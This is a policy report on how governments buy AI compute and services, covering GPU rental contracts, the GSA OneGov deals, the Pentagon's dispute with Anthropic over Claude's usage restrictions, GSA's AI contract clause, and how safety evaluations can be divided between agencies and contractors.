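By year five, one side will badly want to get out of the contract, because either the agency is paying $3 for something that sells for 72 cents or the provider is accepting $3 for something worth $6.22. A long contract therefore does not remove the risk of renegotiation. If the provider is losing money and cannot raise the price, it may skimp on the service.

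H100 rental prices fell for most of 2025, then rose. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44 percent in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

Figures from the data company Ornn show rents dipping in the first quarter of 2026 and then climbing steeply. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that by October, H200 rents had risen 143 percent since January, B200 rents 111 percent and H100 rents 54 percent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the same company's data for rises of 160, 120 and 35 percent. An agency that had fixed its price in October 2025 would have benefited greatly, while one that had signed early in 2025 would first have seen market rents fall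 below its contract price.

Rental prices for small and large clusters of AI chips began to diverge in November 2026. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its prices for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large ones, according to the Chinese site IT Home (2026). Musk was renting out both, so he had an interest in talking up the large ones. If he is right, a testing agency that needs a few hundred chips has less reason to commit for five years than a developer that needs 50,000.

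Buyers who accept the risk of a long contract do not always get much of a discount. In October 2026 a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A one-year lease in another region cost 87,000 yuan a month. The five-year buyer would pay 3.4 percent less for committing to four more years.

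### Who loses if demand for AI falls

The largest known take-or-pay contracts belong to AI developers. Anthropic had to disclose its own when it prepared to go public in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft shown in the table. The dates come from an earlier draft of the prospectus, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which has grown since Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, is very different.

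| Provider | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | exit terms not reported; must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
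| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | 90 days' notice, from 2027 |

The three minimums average about $34 billion a year while all of them are in force. Anthropic pays as the providers deliver the capacity, so it owes nothing for a delayed data centre until it opens. After that, it owes the minimum regardless of demand for Claude.

Many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has been trying to move large customers to contracts with fixed minimums in return for lower prices, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

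Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for its computing deals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the providers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. But it has grown fast. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of the year, which implies about $67 billion a year in the third quarter.

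If demand fell, Anthropic's shareholders would lose first. The company had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. That would cover the three minimums for nearly four years if the company spent money on nothing else. A developer in that position would be tempted to cut work that brings in no revenue, which could include safety testing.

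A take-or-pay contract protects a provider only if the buyer can pay, so if Anthropic ran out of money, its providers and their lenders would bear the losses. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further financing. Amazon's customer and its investment would therefore fail together.

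Under its deal with Anthropic, SpaceX, the provider, carries most of the risk from the start. In late November 2026, Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, although Musk said Anthropic would probably rent more capacity overall. Sen reports that SpaceX was offering those chips to new tenants for about $5 per chip per hour, below the going rate of $6.53. That discount would cost SpaceX about $670 million a year.

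When a government signs a take-or-pay contract, taxpayers, like Anthropic's shareholders, bear the risk of paying for services that go unused. That risk may be worth taking for a service that has to keep running, such as monitoring for misuse, because demand for it is predictable. American agencies can rarely sign such contracts, since the law generally stops them from committing money that Congress has not yet approved. Instead, they have become dependent on AI providers because the providers charged them almost nothing.

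### From $1 a year to paying by use

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, began offering them AI tools under a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced that an agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic offered Claude for the same price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the government had previously paid $191 a year for each ChatGPT user, so an agency with 1,000 users saved $190,999.

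Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI tools to the government, protested GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to GAO within days. It argued that the price departed from commercial practice, risked locking agencies in and would hinder later competition. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports that its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, also said the products had not passed the required security reviews. Ask Sage was losing business to these offers, but its arguments could still be right.

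GAO never ruled on them. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had made the offer by changing the price list in an existing contract with a reseller, Carahsoft, and that GAO does not normally review such changes. It can review a change that goes beyond the original contract, but only if a company that could have bid for that contract complains. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so it counted as a supplier and had no right to bring the case. GAO dismissed the protest over Claude on the same day in December 2025. A government can therefore accept a price that might harm later competition without anyone having standing to challenge it.

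GSA official Laura Stanton defended the $1 trials in 2026 by saying that agencies wanted to try the technology before going through a long purchase. This is a good argument, because officials often cannot say what they want from an AI tool until they have used one, and a $1 trial is much cheaper than a failed contract. By May 2026, 3.4 million government users had access.

But a trial is useful only if someone records the results. Savan Kong, a former Defense Department official, points out in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* that the public figures on government AI count users but don't measure whether the answers were right. The agencies learned that their staff would use chatbots, but they have published much less about which chatbot was worth paying for, which they needed to know when the offers ran out.

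OpenAI's new agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies now pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, at half the normal price. OpenAI has also waived its usual fee of $15 per user per month and requires no minimum spending, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic followed in late October with a 40 percent discount and no minimum, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google extended its 47-cent price until 28 February 2027.

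Paying by use could still be cheaper than the old subscriptions. With the 50 percent discount, an agency would pay more than the old $191 a year per employee only if the average employee used more than about $32 of ChatGPT a month at normal prices. But bills are harder to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. The agency now pays for heavy use, which OpenAI covered under the $1 deal, and OpenAI earns more when answers are longer.

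### Why an agency might stay without a minimum

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new agreements let agencies stop paying whenever they like, but an agency may still find it hard to leave. Garland, a government procurement lawyer, warns of a repeat of what happened with Microsoft, whose software contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs costs $930 million a year. Some of that money pays for software the department would need whoever supplied it.

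An agency can own all its data and still be tied to a provider. Documents and chat records are easy to move, but a fine-tuned model, which the agency has trained further on its own examples, usually works only on the original developer's platform. If the agency has kept the examples, it can train a replacement, but it has to pay for the training and repeat the testing. It can avoid some of this by fine-tuning a model with published weights, which it can run on another company's chips.

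Software can also make it hard to switch providers. An agency may have connected a model to case files, email and search tools that are built for requests and answers in a certain form. The $1 offers generally covered the chat window and left out the interfaces that other software uses to reach a model. Chaillan objected because agencies need those interfaces to build systems that can switch between providers. Switching takes work even with the interfaces. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), 11 of 24 agencies said that using several cloud providers had raised technical issues, such as getting systems to work together.

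Staff also learn which instructions work with a product and build their routines around them, which makes it harder to leave. Garland predicts that employees will become emotionally attached to chatbots, which would make leaving even harder, but he offers no data. The Pentagon's move away from Claude suggests that habits can change within months.

Security approval can keep an agency with its provider even when its staff would be willing to leave. The agency can't use a cheaper rival until the government has cleared that rival to handle its data, which can take months. Fifteen of the 24 agencies in GAO's review had difficulty obtaining authorised cloud services. Approval also favours companies that entered early. In 2025, Ask Sage complained that ChatGPT Enterprise lacked federal security authorisation. By late 2026, OpenAI's agreement covered models in authorised environments, and newer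 competitors now have to catch up.

Removing just one of these costs can make it worthwhile for an agency to switch providers. Suppose an agency pays £1 million a year for a service it will need for four more years, and a rival offers the same service for 20 percent less. Switching would save £800,000 in fees. But moving the data would cost £100,000, rewriting software £300,000, retraining staff £100,000 and getting security approval £400,000, so the agency would lose £100,000 overall. If the rival already had approval, the agency would gain £300,000. Governments that want cheaper AI services could therefore start by approving more providers before any agency needs them.

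## Who controls an AI service after it has been bought?

An agency that pays for an AI model does not automatically decide how it can be used. The supplier's terms may forbid some uses, the developer may have trained the model to refuse others, and the developer decides what the next version will be like. These powers attract little attention until the two sides disagree over them, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in the winter of 2025–26, when the military relied on Claude for its classified work.

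### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

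Military users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser terms of use than the public version. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic kept its bans on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a new term allowing it and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put a similar term into every AI contract.

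Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

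Anthropic received formal notices under two different laws on 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had just written the memo that justified the ban, but he emailed Amodei that same day that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A day or two later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September.

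Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one in March and struck it down on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined him and Judge Henderson dissented. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

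On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

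### Why two courts reached opposite results

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
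| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that Anthropic was not an adversary bent on subversion, because it had announced its restrictions openly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252. But the majority took "manipulate" to include changing a product for good reasons. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model not to do something. Henderson replied that the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage", limit the law to hostile or deceptive acts.

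The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording does not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could stop its contractors from using Claude. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon itself may stop buying it.

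### How much control did Anthropic have?

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic supplies a finished model that runs on systems the company cannot access, so it cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its two bans, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

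The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about future versions. A model that never changes soon falls behind, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon could not use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, but the tests can miss things Anthropic has trained into it. At a hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of any model that replaced it, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of other AI models.

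The Pentagon therefore controlled the copy it was running, while Anthropic controlled the next one and had a contractual say over how the military used either. Other contractors stood between them, including Palantir, whose targeting software used Claude. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. A supplier that cannot see how customers use its product has to ask, and a contract could specify whom it may ask and when.

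Poland has bought a service with a similar split. On 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse a battlefield. The defence minister said that Poland would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this does not settle who updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the deal in the third year.

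### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in the only outside brief that supported the government. It added that a supplier's power to withhold or change a critical technology is a military risk even if the supplier means no harm. In practice, no commander would want to ask a supplier for permission during an attack, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

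Anthropic argued first from its knowledge of the product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI can do. For example, it may be lawful to buy many separate pieces of data about someone, which AI could assemble into a detailed record of that person's life. A promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law does not yet address such uses. Suppliers in other industries also refuse lawful uses of their products. Drug companies, for instance, have refused to sell American prisons drugs for executions.

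The two principles are compatible before anyone signs a contract. A government can refuse to buy a product with conditions attached, and a supplier can refuse to sell without them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. The principles conflict once the government depends on the supplier, because it can no longer refuse the conditions without losing a service it needs.

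An "all lawful uses" term gives the buyer nearly all the residual control rights over how it uses the model. Anthropic's terms gave the Pentagon most of the same rights, with two exceptions that needed interpreting. Suppose an officer has one minute to approve a list of 100 targets that a model has chosen. A ban on autonomous warfare might or might not cover this, and neither side wanted the other to make the final decision.

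The dispute also resembles hold-up. Anthropic had built a special version of Claude and spent 18 months getting a clearance before the Pentagon demanded better terms. The Pentagon was also negotiating a new use of Claude, for which it could fairly ask for new terms, but it threatened to do much more than walk away. Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a threat. According to the National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying might count as a supply-chain risk under the majority's reading.

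If that ruling stands, some companies may charge the government more or build fewer products specifically for it. Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, yet the company went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small firm that sold mainly to the government would have found it much harder to refuse.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January order, its contract should allow any lawful use. A leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, attributed to Amodei, referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". If the layer works, OpenAI's software could block some uses that its contract allows. Anthropic, by contrast, had forbidden two uses but could not block them. OpenAI might still be exposed to the same law, because the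 D.C. Circuit treated restrictions built into a model as manipulation.

### How hard was it to remove Claude?

The 180 days ended in early September. In early October, about seven months after the removal order, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Michael was less definite in November. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that, when asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer did not rule out other uses. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after the ban.

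Seven months is fast for an organisation of the Pentagon's size, and it suggests that a determined buyer can escape lock-in to an AI model. But conditions were favourable, because rivals wanted the work, Anthropic offered to help, and the old model kept running during the switch. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. An agency whose supplier went bankrupt or left without warning might have less time to switch.

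The removal also had costs that its speed does not show. According to Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude, rebuild their tools around other models and remove Claude's connections to their software. The ban covers anything they use in performing a defence contract, but it is unclear whether that includes, for example, an accounting program with Claude built in, so some may remove Claude from the whole company to be safe. These costs will not appear in the Pentagon's budget unless contractors later raise their prices.

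In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. To measure the burden of switching, the Pentagon would have to compare the old and new models on the same tasks and add up the staff time, fees and delays.

### What a standard contract can settle in advance

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, was drafting standard terms for buying AI during the dispute. Its March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*. The Pentagon had demanded something close to this from Anthropic. GSA retreated from the licence term in June, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains.

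GSA issued the final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data will go into the model or come out of it. It generally does not cover a contractor's own back-office use of AI. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the terms may change.

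The government owns its data. Contractors must keep it separate from other customers' data and may not use it to train models for anyone else without permission. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that contractors must provide a summary of any intermediate steps the system records, such as searches or actions by an AI agent. This summary could help an agency find out why something went wrong, though it may omit the relevant step.

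A company selling an AI product may rent the model from one firm and computing power from another. The clause makes the seller responsible for checking these firms and for passing some of its duties on to any that handle government data. The seller must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request.

**Changes and incidents.** Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out the deadlines for telling the government.

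| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days before the change |
| Developer retires a model | 5 working days after the developer tells the contractor |
| Incident affecting government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |

Thirty days' notice is enough time to run a prepared set of tests on a new model but, judging by the Pentagon's seven months, not to replace the supplier if the model fails. When a developer retires a model, the contractor must do its best to provide the successor, but the agency may lose the version it has tested. An agency that uses a model for safety-critical work should ask for longer notice and for the right to keep the old version while it looks for an alternative.

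Contractors must help the government export its data in standard formats and may not obstruct a move to another service. The government can suspend its use of the model at any time. When the contract ends, contractors must delete government data and anything they built specially for the government, including fine-tuned model weights, unless the contracting officer tells them not to. An agency could therefore pay to fine-tune a model, own the result and lose it by default, so it should decide what it wants to keep before signing.

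The clause also makes contractors at fault pay toward the cost of shutting a service down, up to 25 percent of the order's value, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If shutting down a service bought through a $1 million order cost $900,000, the contractor would owe at most $250,000 and the agency would pay at least $650,000.

### What industry objected to

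Companies had two main complaints about the drafts, one of which was about ownership. The March draft gave the government ownership of any customisation made during a contract. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* warned that this might include the software connecting a commercial model to a government database, and that the contractor could then not reuse that software for other customers. The final clause gives contractors more protection for technology they already owned.

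The other complaint was about responsibility for other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that developers that publish their models' weights cannot accept duties toward the government, because they may never see any government data or even know that the government is using their models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called these duties unworkable and asked GSA to phase them in.

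The objection is partly right, because a contractor cannot make a large developer reveal what it changed in a model. But the contractor chooses the model, and the agency often has no contract with the developer. If the contractor had no responsibility, it would have less reason to choose a developer that gives proper notice. GSA's final version is a reasonable compromise, because it passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

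The clause's treatment of published models makes less sense. Contractors must pass the foreign-control rules on to developers that publish only a model's weights, but not to those that also publish its code and training data. Yet an agency that holds a copy of the weights can keep running the model if the developer withdraws it. If the extra duties discourage contractors from offering weights-only models, the clause will make lock-in harder to avoid.

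GSA dropped most of its requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles", which companies and civil-liberties groups had criticised as vague. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop (*‘Hallelujah’*) that officials could use this phrase to reject suppliers whose models' answers they disliked.

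### Terms that might have helped the Pentagon

GSA's clause would not have prevented the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it covers purchases made through GSA and the Pentagon's own digital office signed that agreement. The clause also does not settle which uses a supplier may forbid. Three stronger contract terms are a requirement for a tested fallback provider, a right for the buyer to take over the service, and payment based on results.

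A tested fallback would have helped most. If a second model had already been doing some of the classified work, the Pentagon could have let Anthropic's contract end and moved the rest to that model within weeks. The Pentagon would have had less reason to threaten Anthropic, and Anthropic would have had less power over military operations.

Suppose losing a service costs an agency £2 million a month until a replacement is working. A seven-month gap would cost £14 million, while a backup that took over in half a month would limit the loss to £1 million, saving £13 million. If the agency sees a 10 percent chance of losing its supplier in any year, the backup is worth up to £1.3 million a year.

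A step-in right lets the buyer run a service itself, or appoint someone else to run it, if the provider fails or leaves. Governments use these rights in contracts for privately run infrastructure. They suit secure hosting and monitoring for misuse, provided the buyer has access to the site, the encryption keys and people who know the system.

A step-in right would have done less for the Pentagon, which already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. The right could have given the Pentagon clear permission to keep using them while it changed providers, but would not have supplied new versions. Anthropic would also have refused any takeover that removed its two bans. A workable contract term might have let the Pentagon run the existing model for a year under the existing restrictions.

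Payment by result would not have helped, because nobody was complaining about Claude's performance. Hegseth himself said it had "exquisite capabilities". Paying by result suits work that is easy to check, such as sorting forms, but it can backfire in safety work. A firm paid for each misuse it reports will raise false alarms, and one paid a bonus for a year without incidents has a reason to hide them.

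An agency can reduce this problem by planting fake attacks as tests. Suppose it pays a monitoring firm £80,000 a month, plus £400 for each of 50 fake attacks that the firm catches. A firm that caught 45 would earn £98,000. Raising false alarms would not increase its earnings, as long as it had to pay for needless alerts and did not know which attacks were fake. But the firm would learn to catch the kinds of attack that the agency had thought of planting, so most of the fee should stay fixed.

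The Pentagon and Anthropic also needed a way to settle borderline cases. They could have defined autonomous warfare with worked examples and appointed a small panel of people with security clearances to rule on new cases. In an emergency, the military could have acted first and explained itself to the panel afterwards, so that no commander had to ask a company for permission. These terms would not have fully protected Anthropic, because an agency generally cannot sign away powers that Congress has given it, such as declaring a supplier a security risk.

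## Which parts of AI safety evaluation can be contracted out?

An AI safety evaluation involves six jobs that different organisations can do: choosing a risk, building a test for it, getting access to the model, running the test, interpreting the result and deciding what to do about it. A government can buy help with all six, but it should choose the risks and make the final decision itself, and it needs enough expert staff to understand the other four jobs.

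### Six steps, from choosing a risk to acting on the result

For example, an agency and a contractor could share the work of testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

| Step | What a contractor can do | What the agency should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Run workshops, describe how the harm might happen, propose thresholds | The choice of risks and of how much danger to accept |
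| Build the test | Write questions and software, recruit biologists | Classified material and a secret set of questions |
| Get access | Explain what access the test needs | The agreement with the developer |
| Run the test | Run it and keep full records | The power to stop it, and the means to repeat a sample |
| Interpret the result | Explain what it means and how certain it is | Staff who can challenge the explanation |
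| Decide what follows | Give advice | The decision to allow, restrict or warn |

If an agency asks a biosecurity firm which risk is most urgent, the firm may well choose biology, because that is what it knows and sells. How much danger the public should accept is also a political question, and no contractor has the authority to stop a developer from releasing a model.

The middle steps are hard to separate. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that interpreting a test's results often requires knowing a lot about how it was made. Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions about laboratory problems correctly. That would be alarming if expert virologists scored 35 percent, and less so if they scored 90 percent. The score would mean little if the testers had given the model poor instructions. An agency that buys only the score cannot tell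 which of these is true, so it should send some of its own staff to help build the test.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who controls the computing and access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. Local researchers who designed a test never had more than partial independence when others controlled the computing, data, funding or model access. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts evaluators as independent only if they can run and repeat their tests. But a joint exercise in 2025 shows how the problem arises. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running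 a model.

A rich government could end up in Kenya's position by signing a careless contract. If a firm owns the test software and holds the access agreement with the developer, the agency that paid for the test may not be able to repeat it after the contract ends.

### Who should build the test?

Thurnherr and colleagues concentrate on building tests. Their memo, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four approaches.

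| Who builds the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independent and secure; can use classified information | Expensive; does little to develop outside evaluators |
| The institute and contractors together | Adds specialist skills; the institute can oversee the work and use classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Outside groups, with grants | More experiments and replication; develops outside evaluators | Less oversight and public accountability |
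| AI developers | Expert and cheap | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these approaches, but the memo numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed to understand it, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, and how much reason the test's builder has to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the level of access to the model, the cost, the technical skill needed, and how easily others can check that the test works.

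An agency applies the criteria in two stages. It first rules out organisations that could not build the test, perhaps because they lack security clearance or access to the model. It then compares the remaining candidates on speed and on whether they are independent enough given the size of the risk. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the agency also asks whether it could detect a bad test, and how quickly.

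One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The table compares it with a routine reliability test, which checks whether a model still answers tax questions correctly when users reword them.

| | Advanced biological weapon | Reliability on tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| Secret information | Probably classified | None |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary use |
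| Who could build the test | A few government bodies | Many firms, and the developer |
| Who suffers if the test is bad | The public, perhaps catastrophically | Mainly the agency and its users |
| Can the buyer check the test? | With difficulty | Easily, by comparing answers with the tax rules |
| Best choice | A government institute | The cheapest competent firm |

Some tests of biological risk can be done outside government, however. An evaluator can test whether a model helps people who have only public information by comparing how well they perform relevant tasks with and without the model. This requires expert biologists but probably no classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues propose paying several outside groups to develop such tests, and possibly also requiring AI developers to produce some that others can verify.

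The method has no rule for when the criteria conflict. For example, if a test is both urgent and secret, the government institute may be the only body with clearance and also the slowest. The memo does not claim to settle every case. Some of its co-authors work for evaluators, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, that would benefit from its preference for funding outside groups.

### How three governments divide the work

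The United Kingdom does the most evaluation in-house. As of late 2026, AISI still tests the most advanced models with its own staff. It also publishes Inspect, its testing software, so that others can build on it. It buys specialist help when needed, as in its £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK. This arrangement is expensive, but it means AISI has people who know from experience how a test can go wrong.

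The United States relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply model versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

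By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". It leads the government's unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move would bring the testers closer to the people who decide how to respond to their results, but it could also make unwelcome results harder for them to report.

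CAISSI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tried giving more of the work to a contractor. In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced that the institute had chosen it as its first approved outside evaluator. The two would design tests together, and developers could have Scale AI test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI. NIST's description of CAISSI in November 2026 still provides for agreements with evaluators but does not name any, so it is unclear whether Scale AI has kept this role.

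The European Union buys the most from outside. The AI Office's May 2025 tender has five lots for specific dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider risks to society. So the Commission chose the broad risks itself. The tests its contractors build stay private to the Commission, according to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. FAR.AI's consortium, with SecureBio and the research groups SaferAI and GovAI, is less than a year into its three-year contract.

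Contracting out gives the AI Office specialists quickly, but the office may struggle to judge their work. It can get a second opinion from the 60 independent experts whom the EU appointed in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). It also gained some experience of testing by running tests that other institutes had designed, during the joint exercises that Adan and colleagues studied.

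### How much access does an evaluator need?

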